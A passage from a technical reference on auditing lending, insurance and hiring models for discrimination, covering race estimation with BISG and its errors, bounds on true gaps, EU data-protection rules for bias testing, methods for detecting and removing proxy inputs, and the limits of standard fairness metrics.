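Many testers assign each person to the likeliest group. Suppose 300 applicants share the surname and district in the example. About 100 of them are Black, but the tester counts all 300 as white. If the lender approved 50 of the 100 Black applicants and 160 of the 200 white ones, the tester records 210 approvals for 300 white applicants. The 50 Black refusals are missing from the Black total and lower the recorded white approval rate from 80% to 70%.

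Errors like this also distort estimates of each group's size. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every registered voter in Florida to one group, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. When they instead added up voters' probabilities of belonging to each group, they underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

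Suppose the true approval rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and a quarter of the people in each assigned group belong to the other. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the outcome, so misassigned people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group. The rate for assigned group A is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, and for assigned group B it is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%. The tester therefore measures a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20. In general, the gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates, here one half.

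The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.87, crossing the 0.8 warning line, so a system that should have raised a warning passes. The detection floor also rises, since a tester needs roughly four times as many applicants to detect a gap half as large. Estimated membership also weakens the signs that an input is a proxy, so Sharma recommends lower thresholds when searching for proxies.

Weighting people by their probabilities avoids forcing anyone into one group, but it can still hide differences between groups. Each of the 300 applicants above would count as one third Black and two thirds white. The tester would then calculate a 70% approval rate for both groups, when the real rates are 50% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants. McCartan and colleagues measured this error in North Carolina, where voters report their race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic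 registration was 54.6 points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1.

Their correction, BIRDiE, raised the estimate to 48.5. It assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. This assumption is often plausible, but it fails if the system reacts to names themselves, which paired tests with altered names are designed to detect.

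### How errors inflate or create a gap

Real errors are rarely independent of the outcome, because address often affects both the estimate of race and the decision. The bank from the start of this reference approves everyone from North and refuses everyone from South. Its true approval rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B. North has more A applicants and South has more B applicants, so a tester who assigns people by area counts all of North as A and all of South as B, and measures a gap of 100 points instead of 30. Weighting would give the right answer here, because the bank treats the two groups alike within each area.

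Chen and colleagues also construct a lender that approves group B more often than group A within each neighbourhood but favours the richer neighbourhood, where more of group A lives. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning applicants to groups by neighbourhood gives a gap of 46. With different numbers, this method can show a gap where none exists. Suppose the rich area has 70 A and 30 B applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 90%, while the poor area has 30 A and 70 B applicants, with rates of 20% and 30%. The lender approves 48% of each group overall, but a tester who counts everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B measures approval rates of 69% for A and 27% for B.

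Xin and colleagues examined how this works in regression audits, which compare groups while holding factors such as age constant. They took 1,851,858 licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter file, which lists each person's reported race, and also estimated everyone's race with BIFSG. They assigned each person the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. All the premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race could affect them only through ZIP code, age and gender.

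About 74% of the people BIFSG labelled Black reported being Black, and 86% of those it labelled white reported being white. But it labelled nearly a third of Black voters white. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their reported group. The gap between Black and white drivers was then $2.66 a month by reported race but $1.71 by estimated race. With the original premiums, estimated race gave a gap of $3.42, 29% larger than the gap by reported race.

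The likely reason is that a Black driver in a mostly white area tends to be classified as white. Those classified as Black come disproportionately from areas with many Black residents, and if premiums are higher there, the gap grows. Xin and colleagues found that errors varied with a ZIP code's racial make-up. Even after they adjusted for that and for local income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining errors correlated with differences in premiums.

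| Gap from white drivers, $ a month | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unadjusted | 2.66 | 3.42 |
| Asian, unadjusted | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Hispanic, unadjusted | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Black, adjusted | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Asian, adjusted | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic, adjusted | 1.08 | 1.14 |

Adjusting for age, gender and the three neighbourhood measures brought the Asian and Hispanic estimates close to the truth but left the estimated Black gap 31% too large, so a tester can't count on control variables to remove the error. The premiums are averages, not what these voters paid, so the study is evidence about the estimation method and not about discrimination by insurers in North Carolina.

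Regulators could nonetheless come to rely on such audits. Colorado's 2023 draft rules would require life insurers to estimate race with BIFSG and use a regression to test for racial gaps. A large enough gap would trigger a closer look at individual inputs. This seems a reasonable use of estimated race if the size of the gap isn't treated as proof either way. Testers should be especially careful when they suspect discrimination by postcode, because that is when estimates based on address are most likely to exaggerate the gap.

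### Bounds on the true gap

Kallus and colleagues conclude that any single figure for the gap is unreliable unless the tester makes strong assumptions. The lender's data link surname and address to the decision, and census data link surname and address to race, but neither dataset links race to the decision. Many different gaps are therefore consistent with both datasets, and adding more applicants does not change this. Kallus and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest of these gaps, a method called partial identification.

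In the BISG example, the tester knows that about 100 of the 300 applicants are Black, 200 are white and 210 got loans.

- At most, all 100 Black applicants got loans. Then 110 of the 200 white applicants did too, and Black applicants are ahead by 45 points (100% against 55%).
- At the other extreme, all 200 white applicants got loans, which leaves 10 for Black applicants. White applicants are then ahead by 90 points (100% against 10%).

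The true gap of 30 points in favour of white applicants lies inside this wide range. The range narrows when surname and address predict race almost perfectly. If 95 of 100 applicants with the same surname and address are Black and 60 of the 100 got loans, between 55 and 60 of those loans went to Black applicants, so their approval rate lies between 58% and 63%. The range also narrows when nearly everyone with the same surname and address gets the same decision. The tester repeats the calculation for every combination of surname and address, then adds up the lowest possible loan counts and, separately, the highest.

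Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011–12 for which they knew the applicants' reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so they used county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. Random sampling error was small, so more applications would hardly have narrowed them. In a second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges.

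If the range includes zero, the result is inconclusive, and reporting it that way avoids both a false accusation and a false clearance. A range that excludes zero is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on how the errors relate to the decisions, though it still depends on accurate probabilities of group membership.

The most direct way to narrow a wide range is to survey a random sample of applicants, so that both race and decision are known for each person. With 400 people from each group, a tester could estimate a 20-point gap in approval rates to within about 6 points. Selective non-response could still distort the result, so the tester should compare the approval rate among those who replied with the rate in the full sample.

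### Rules on using sensitive data for testing

Laws meant to prevent discrimination can make it harder to detect. In the US, as Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, most technical methods for reducing bias need data on group membership or proxies for it, while the law strongly prefers decisions made without such data. Fear of liability has discouraged firms from measuring bias. As a compromise, New York's insurance regulator in 2024 encouraged insurers to test for unequal outcomes but didn't expect them to collect more data to do so, and it accepted group membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

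In Europe the main obstacle is data protection law. With limited exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive matters. Age and sex are not on the list, so discrimination based on them is easier to test for. Estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid the rule. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that an estimate is sensitive data even if it is wrong, and that a surname or postcode can become sensitive data when an organisation uses it to make the estimate.

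The EU's AI Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced it with a new Article 4a. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems whose biases are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a doesn't oblige these additional organisations to test. Anyone who relies on it may process sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

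1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
4. The organisation doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
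5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards".

The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from sending its applicants' ethnicity to a trusted third party. Article 4a doesn't specify whether an auditor under contract counts as an "other party". An outside tester may have to work inside the company's systems, or send in code and receive only group totals. In either case, the tester should settle the arrangement with a data protection lawyer before anyone collects the data.

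## Finding proxies among a model's inputs

US lenders have looked for proxies in their models for decades, mostly by reviewing one input at a time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this work. Most firms start with a qualitative review, in which someone checks whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A quantitative review then looks for inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many firms keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. A model may not use a red input, and a yellow one needs further analysis. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit regulation, so practice may have changed since.

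This kind of review should catch postcodes, but it can miss proxies formed by combining inputs, and inputs that identify only a small part of the group. A tester who has the data and the model can search more thoroughly by asking first what the inputs could reveal about an applicant's group, and then what the model does with that information. To answer either question, the tester needs a record or an estimate of each applicant's group.

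### Predicting the group from the inputs

A tester can check whether the inputs reveal group membership by training a second model to predict the group from them. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a test in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They measure how well the second model predicts by its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one group is much smaller than the other. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, a model that never predicts membership is right 90% of the time. Its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as for random guessing, because it is wrong about every member and right about everyone else.

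Feldman and colleagues proved a link between this error rate and the impact ratio. Suppose a lender could build a rule from the inputs that approves a share β of the disadvantaged group and has an impact ratio of 0.8 or less. The rule would approve at least 1.25β of the advantaged group. A tester could use the rule to predict group membership by guessing that everyone it approves is in the advantaged group and everyone else is in the disadvantaged group. This guess is wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and at most 1 − 1.25β of the advantaged group, so its balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − β/8. If even the best predictor has a higher error rate, no rule built from these inputs can approve β of the disadvantaged group and have an impact ratio of 0.8 or less.

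For the bank that approves only applicants from North, β is 50%, so the threshold is 43.75%. Guessing that applicants from North belong to group A and those from South to group B is wrong for 20% of A and 50% of B. The average error is 35%, which is below the threshold, so postcode predicts group well enough to produce a failing impact ratio. The bank's actual ratio is 0.625.

The test needs no access to the lender's model, and it covers any model trained on the same data. But a clearance can be wrong if the predictor is weak and misses a pattern that the lender's model finds. Weerts and colleagues recommend predicting the group with the same type of model the organisation uses for its decisions. The test also becomes less useful when the organisation selects very few people. If an employer hires 4% of the disadvantaged group's applicants, the threshold is 49.5%, which is hard to distinguish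 from guessing. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the group without hiring them.

A failed test shows only that discrimination is possible. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that, with enough inputs, a tester can expect to predict any protected group. A lender whose model takes thousands of inputs will probably fail, so the tester has to find out whether the model uses what those inputs reveal about group membership.

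### Testing which parts of a model act as proxies

Datta and colleagues treat part of a model as a proxy if it is strongly associated with the group and has an appreciable influence on the decision. They show why both conditions are needed with the example of a bank that lends in four postcode areas, two of them white and two Black. The table adapts their example with invented numbers. The four areas are the same size, each has residents of only one race, and half the people in each are keen to borrow. Association runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other).

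| Who gets an offer | Part of the rule | Association of the decision with race | Association of the part with race | Influence of the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the white areas | Is the area white? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in one white and one Black area | Is it one of these two areas? | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keen people in white areas, reluctant people in Black areas | Is the area white? | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

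The second rule is harmless because its use of the postcode has nothing to do with race. A tester who looked only at what postcodes reveal would still object to all three rules, since each uses the postcode and the postcode always reveals race. Under the third rule, the bank makes its offers in Black areas to the people least likely to accept them, but a tester who compared only offer rates would clear it because half of each race gets an offer. Influence alone can't distinguish the rules either, because it is the same for all three.

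In practice the test has four steps.

1. Split the model into parts. In a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes/no questions, a part is a single question or a whole branch.
2. Calculate each part's output for every applicant, and measure its association with the group.
3. Replace the part's output with that of a randomly chosen other applicant, leave the rest alone, and count how often the decision changes. This is the part's influence.
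4. List the parts that exceed a threshold on both measures, and have a person judge whether each use is acceptable.

Datta and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, about 48,000 US census records that researchers often use for such work. They trained a decision tree to predict high income, as a stand-in for a loan decision, and left out gender. The first question in the tree was about the person's relationship to the householder, and possible answers included "husband" and "wife". The answer was significantly associated with gender and strongly influenced the prediction. In a tree trained on Japanese credit records, the first question was whether the applicant had a job. The answer's association with gender was four times that of the final decision (0.020 against 0.005), but a lender could perhaps justify the question as relevant to creditworthiness.

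A model's parts can also have stronger associations with race than the model as a whole, so testing them separately can explain a low overall result. New Haven's fire department used one exam rule for promotions to lieutenant and captain, which led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with race, compared with 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white. These are small differences among 118 candidates, so the case illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the exam.

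The method requires full access to the model, and its results depend on how the developers wrote the program. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's behaviour can satisfy four conditions that each seem reasonable. They therefore examine the program's text, so two models that make identical decisions can get different results. A developer who wanted to hide a proxy could rewrite the program so that no single part contains it.

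A tester who can only submit applications and read the scores can use a simpler check. Weerts and colleagues suggest changing the suspected proxy in an affected person's application and seeing whether the decision changes. For a numerical input such as income, the tester can plot the score across the whole range of values. There is no agreed threshold for influence. According to Weerts and colleagues, European case law requires a proxy to have had a significant influence on the decision, but not to have been its main cause.

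### Proxies that identify only part of a group

Measures of association usually describe an average over all applicants. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and a yes/no input is "yes" for 5% of the group and for nobody else. A "yes" identifies a member with certainty, but the input's correlation with membership is only about 0.21, because 95% of the group has a "no" like everyone else. The association measure of Datta and colleagues is about 0.03, and the balanced error rate is 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

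The balanced error rate is a fair guide to the impact ratio in this case. If a lender approved half of each group and then refused everyone with a "yes", the approval rate of the group that has those answers would still be at least 45%, for an impact ratio of at least 0.9. But the lender would have refused those people because of something that only members of their group have. That matters for disparate treatment, and for direct discrimination in Europe, where a proxy need only identify part of the group.

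Weerts and colleagues found that in the Adult data, the mutual information between relationship and sex, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link is much clearer in a simple table of counts, where all but one of the 19,716 husbands are men and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women.

In November 2026, Sharma proposed a test that looks for the most revealing part of an input. The tester divides the input's values into regions, calculates the group's share of the people in each region, and takes the highest share. The input counts as a proxy if this share reaches a threshold T:

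T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, or its base rate. B is the strength of evidence the tester requires, expressed as a Bayes factor. The region must be B times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%.

The threshold varies so that the test is equally strict for groups of every size. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for a 3% group but only 4.75 for an 80% group, so the test would almost never flag proxies for small minorities. The tester can also calculate the Bayes factor from an observed result. If a 3% group makes up 45% of a region, the odds that a resident belongs to it are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, compared with 0.03/0.97, or 0.031, overall. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes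 factor of about 26. That exceeds 19, so the test flags the input, even though most people in the region don't belong to the group.

Sharma compared the test with several average measures on 10,000 simulated records, 20% of them from the group. The table shows the results for the strongest proxies. AUC is the chance that an input ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cramér's V also measures association, on a scale from 0 to 1.

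| Simulated input | Group's share of the most revealing region | Correlation | AUC | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the input | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Members concentrated in one tenth of the range | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| "Yes" for 1% of people, nearly all members | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Correlation and AUC almost completely missed the concentration in one tenth of the range, because it lay in the middle and so did not raise or lower members' average value. Cramér's V detected it. All three measures were poor at detecting the rare "yes", and a tester who used the same cut-off for every input would probably have missed it.

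### Region size, chance findings and the choice of B

Small regions can reveal small pockets of a group, but they also produce false alarms. If half of all applicants are women, a region of five people will be all women by chance about once in 32 times, so an input with 200 such regions would produce about six false alarms. In a region of 50 people, the probability of reaching the 95% threshold by chance is about one in a trillion. Fixed boundaries can also hide a real pocket by splitting it between two regions, which makes it look weaker in both. Overlapping regions avoid this but require many more comparisons.

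Because the test picks the highest of many shares, random variation pushes the result upwards. Sharma recommends comparing a lower confidence bound on the share, rather than the share itself, with the threshold. If 18 of 40 people in a region belong to the 3% group, the share is 45% but the lower bound is about 33%, so the input passes at B = 19. With 180 of 400 people, the share is the same but the bound rises to about 41%, so the test flags the input. The bound does not correct for the number of regions, inputs and groups that the tester examines, which can be in the thousands. A stricter confidence level helps, as does checking each flagged region on data not used in the search.

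Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation that runs the test. With B = 19, the test flagged Haiti and Jamaica as countries of origin that reveal that a person in the Adult data is Black. The lower bounds for these two countries imply Bayes factors of 94 and 65, so a lender that had chosen B = 100 would have cleared both. In another experiment, Sharma used B = 3, a conventional level for evidence worth reporting, and flagged an input that would not have come close to being flagged at B = 19.

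Sharma suggests using the Bayes factors of inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for B. This would give lenders a consistent standard, but it would also build past tolerance of proxies into the test. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The legal caps proposed in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would set the threshold instead of leaving it to lenders. Until such caps exist, a tester should choose B before seeing the results and publish the implied Bayes factor for every input, so readers can apply their own threshold.

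### Checking whether an input predicts the outcome within each group

Sharma's test does not use the outcome that the model predicts. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, published on the company's website, describes a method based on that outcome. In its example, people called James and Mary repay loans less often than people called Michael and Jessica. The first two names were most common among babies born in the 1950s and the other two in the 1990s, so the names may predict default only because they indicate age. The test measures how well an input predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then repeats the measurement within a single group. An input that loses most of its predictive power within the group is probably a proxy. This criterion is close to Prince and Schwarcz's explanatory definition.

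The two tests use different definitions of a proxy and can give different results, so a tester should report both. "Husband" fails Sharma's test for sex, but it may pass Upstart's test if husbands repay more reliably than other men. An input with a weak link to age everywhere could pass Sharma's test but fail Upstart's if age were the only reason it predicted default.

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites a stricter standard proposed by Bartlett and colleagues. They consider an input illegitimate if it remains significantly correlated with race or ethnicity after one accounts for the fundamental factors behind credit risk. Income could fail this test even if it predicted default well within every group. The test is hard to apply because those factors are hidden, and a tester has to infer them from recorded defaults, which may contain label bias.

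### Finding combined proxies

All the tests of single inputs, including Sharma's, can miss a set of inputs that together reveal the group. Checking combinations one by one soon becomes impractical. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 pairs by chance. Weerts and colleagues suggest search methods that concentrate on promising combinations and subgroups, but these can still flag some by chance.

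Testers can avoid checking a long list of combinations by predicting the group from all the inputs at once. This can show that a combined proxy exists without showing which inputs form it. Removing one input at a time may not identify them either, because if two inputs carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing. Testers can also build a combination by hand if they already suspect a link. For the boys' school that began to admit girls, Weerts and colleagues would create a new input for having attended while the school was single-sex. Weerts and colleagues doubt that anyone could anticipate every link in location data, where visits to a place of worship or a women's toilet can reveal protected attributes.

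For linear models, which add up weighted inputs to produce a score, a computer can search all combinations efficiently. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts the association-and-influence test for this purpose. It considers every set of terms in the model, as well as fractions of terms. To see why fractions matter, suppose a model subtracts 10 points for every $100 an applicant spends on clothes and adds 7 points for every $100 spent on menswear. Each input alone might reveal little about sex. But 70% of the first term plus all of the second equals a deduction of 7 points for every $100 spent on clothes other than menswear, which penalises most women.

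The method of Yeom and colleagues finds the most influential combination of inputs whose association with the group exceeds a chosen level. The exact calculation can be too slow, so they also offer a fast approximation, which can raise false alarms but does not miss a proxy that meets their definition. A tester can exempt an input that has an accepted justification and see which proxies remain. In one of two police datasets they examined, the strongest proxy became much weaker after such an exemption, which suggests that a single input was largely responsible for its strength.

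Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for combined proxies in one decision at a time. They find a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and check whether everyone who could have that set belongs to the same group. Their example uses German credit records that contain no single women who wanted a car loan. An applicant called Yahya gets a good rating, and the features that guarantee it include being single and wanting a car loan. The explanation never mentions gender but can apply only to men. A person can check the explanations this method produces, but Sonna and Grastien present it as a proof of concept limited to yes/no features. It also depends on rules about which combinations of features can occur, and one single woman who wanted a car loan would break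 the rule in the example.

None of these methods reliably finds a proxy that a model has spread over many small parts. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss many expressions that have little influence individually but a lot together. They also consider their approach impractical for deep neural networks. With photographs, even a tester who suspects a particular proxy may be unable to change only that feature. Weerts and colleagues explain that testing for skin colour would require images that differ only in skin colour.

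### Removing, coarsening or adjusting a proxy

The usual remedy is to remove the input. How much this worsens the model's predictions depends on how much information the input adds to the others. In an experiment on Californian census data, Sharma's test at B = 3 flagged education as a proxy for membership of the "some other race" category, because the group made up a high share of people without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC from about 0.90 to 0.89.

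Overlap between inputs limits the loss of accuracy when a developer removes one, but it also lets the model recover the removed information from the others. If the relationship input were removed from the Adult data, marital status would still help predict sex, because 89% of the people in ordinary civilian marriages in that data are men. After any removal, the tester should retrain the model, predict the group again from the remaining inputs, and compare the balanced error rates before and after. If the rate has hardly changed, the remaining inputs still predict the group about as well as before.

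Coarsening an input means merging its revealing values with others. Sharma's example is capping the length of credit history so that it no longer identifies older applicants. In the Adult data, a developer could replace "husband" and "wife" with "spouse". About 89% of spouses are men, so the Bayes factor for being male would fall from over 2,500 to about 4. The new value would pass at B = 19 but not at B = 3. The input would still show who is married, which is probably most of what a lender could legitimately want from it.

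Feldman and colleagues adjust the values themselves, moving each person to a common scale while preserving the person's rank within their group. If the median test score is 550 for women and 400 for men, a woman and a man at their group's median both receive 475. Full adjustment of numerical inputs removes the link between each input and the group, but it can make predictions less accurate. They measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate for the outcome. Full adjustment for gender on the Adult data reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72%, while full adjustment for age on a German credit dataset reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Partial adjustment reduces accuracy less but leaves more of the link. The method also requires each applicant's group, so its use by a US lender would probably conflict with the rule against using race or sex in a credit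 decision.

Another remedy keeps the same inputs but changes how the model is trained. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes a method that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The developer includes the protected attribute during training, so that the model doesn't use other inputs as proxies for it, and then gives everyone the same value for that attribute when the model makes decisions. If names predict default only through age, a model trained with age as an input should learn to give names no weight. Inputs that predict default for other reasons keep their weight. Sharma notes that it is unsettled whether the law permits developers to use group data even during development.

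Sharma's own remedy adds a correction to each applicant's value for the flagged input. A second model calculates the correction from the applicant's other inputs. It is trained to lower the group's share of the most revealing region while keeping the corrections small. The method needs group data for training but not for later decisions. The table shows the results for education in the Californian data.

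| Version of the education input | Group's share of the most revealing region | Gain in AUC compared with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 20% | −0.0003 |
| Moderate adjustment | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11% | 0 |

The moderate adjustment kept about three quarters of the input's value and eliminated most of the excess share, while noise destroyed the value and worked less well. But the decision model still receives the other inputs used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn to calculate the correction itself, subtract it and recover the original education level. So although the adjusted input passes a test of single inputs, the inputs together may reveal as much about the group as before. To check such a remedy, a tester should predict the group from the complete set of adjusted inputs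 and then repeat the influence test on the retrained model.

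## How a discriminating system can pass standard fairness metrics

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 600 applicants would repay and 400 would default. The bank has long had branches where group A lives and knows those applicants' payment histories, so it approves exactly the 600 who would repay. It knows little about group B's applicants except their addresses. It refuses the 400 group B applicants who live in Eastside, where no one from group A lives, and approves the other 600.

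| | Group A | Group B, Eastside | Group B, elsewhere | Group B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Good payers refused | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Bad payers approved | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Bad payers refused | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 60% in both groups, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the bank has refused 200 reliable payers from group B because of their address, and none from group A.

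### Errors that cancel out within a group

The bank passes a comparison of approval rates because it refuses 200 good payers from group B in Eastside and approves 200 bad payers from the same group elsewhere. The approval rate counts everyone who gets a loan, regardless of whether they would repay it. The true positive rate shows the problem because it covers only good payers, and the bank approves 100% of those in group A but 67% of those in group B. The false positive rates also differ, at 0% for A and 50% for B.

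An employer can hire the right number of minority candidates without hiring the best ones. In an example from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering, while the most talented people in the majority go into finance. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits economists may overlook the strongest minority candidates. Firms can also do this on purpose. The paper cites a report that some firms, whose auditors count minority interviews, invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. A firm can then point to those candidates' poor results as a reason to hire fewer people from the minority.

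A calibration test would not detect the bank's discrimination either. Suppose the bank gives each applicant a score equal to the repayment rate among all the applicants it cannot distinguish from that person. Members of group A score either 100% or 0%, applicants from Eastside score 50%, and the rest of group B scores 67%. Every score is accurate on average. The bank approves everyone who scores above 60%, so it can truthfully say it applies the same standard to everyone.

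*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that deliberately scores applicants by zip code alone, ignoring their income and credit history, so that it can refuse nearly all Black applicants. An inexperienced developer who leaves out important predictors can get the same result by accident. A tester should be suspicious if one group's scores bunch together while the other's spread out. The tester can then add more data about individuals and retrain the model. If payment histories separate good payers from bad ones in the same zip code, the bank could have told them apart.

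An impact ratio between 0.8 and 1 is also weaker evidence of fairness than many testers assume. If the bank approved 60% of A and 51% of B, the ratio would be 0.85, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) notes that the US employment regulator calls the 0.8 threshold "merely a rule of thumb". Courts also look at statistical significance, so a tester should report it alongside the ratio.

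### Subgroups hidden by averages

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population that is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A system approves all black men and all white women, and nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. If good payers are equally common in all four subgroups, the true positive rates also match between races and between sexes. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

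One measure of the problem is a subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. For black women, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A subgroup with the same gap but only 1% of the population gets 0.005, so testers concerned about small minorities should also look at the gap by itself.

Checking one subgroup is easy, but ten yes/no attributes divide people into 1,024 subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is known to work in every case. Their proof also suggests a practical method, in which the tester trains an ordinary model to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes. If a combination of attributes predicts refusal, the tester should investigate that subgroup. To compare false positive rates, the tester does the same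 using only people with bad outcomes. A search that finds nothing is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have missed a pattern.

If testers search every possible subgroup, they will always find one that an imperfect system treats unfairly, because the people it misjudges are themselves a subgroup. Testers should therefore decide in advance which kinds of subgroup to consider, and confirm any finding on fresh data.

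A search limited to protected attributes would miss the discrimination in Eastside, because the bank's victims share a district as well as a group. The tester should therefore also combine group membership with suspected proxies such as district, school or employer. This search is needed even after developers apply common methods for making models fairer. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), these methods often equalise results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between combined subgroups.

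### Errors in the recorded outcomes

The true positive rate revealed the discrimination only because the table shows who would have repaid. Suppose the bank's records list everyone it refused in Eastside as a bad risk. Group B then appears to contain only 400 good payers, all of whom got loans, so its true positive rate rises to 100%. It also appears to contain 600 bad payers, and the bank approved 200 of them, so the false positive rate is 33%, compared with 0% for group A. The bank now seems lenient towards group B, and a tester who trusted the records might advise it to become stricter.

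This is label bias, which police records often contain too. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some developers of crime prediction models use arrests for violent crime rather than arrests for minor offences, because researchers believe those records are less biased. The best-known case outside criminal justice is a US health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were.

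Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of label bias by adding it to seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data, then trained models on that data and tested them on unaltered data. They measured proxy strength by how well a second model could predict group membership from the other inputs (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing). The table shows five of their eight comparisons.

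| Data and disadvantaged group | Strength of proxies (AUC) | True positive gap with no outcomes changed | With 20% changed | With all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult census data, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Florida reoffending records, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
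| US employment data, people of colour | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Label bias did the most harm where proxies were strong. A model that can recognise the group through proxies learns to lower its predictions for that group only. If the proxies are weak, the false records lower predictions for similar people in both groups, so the gap between the groups grows less. Removing the inputs most correlated with the group weakened the effect. A tester who finds strong proxies therefore has another reason to check the records.

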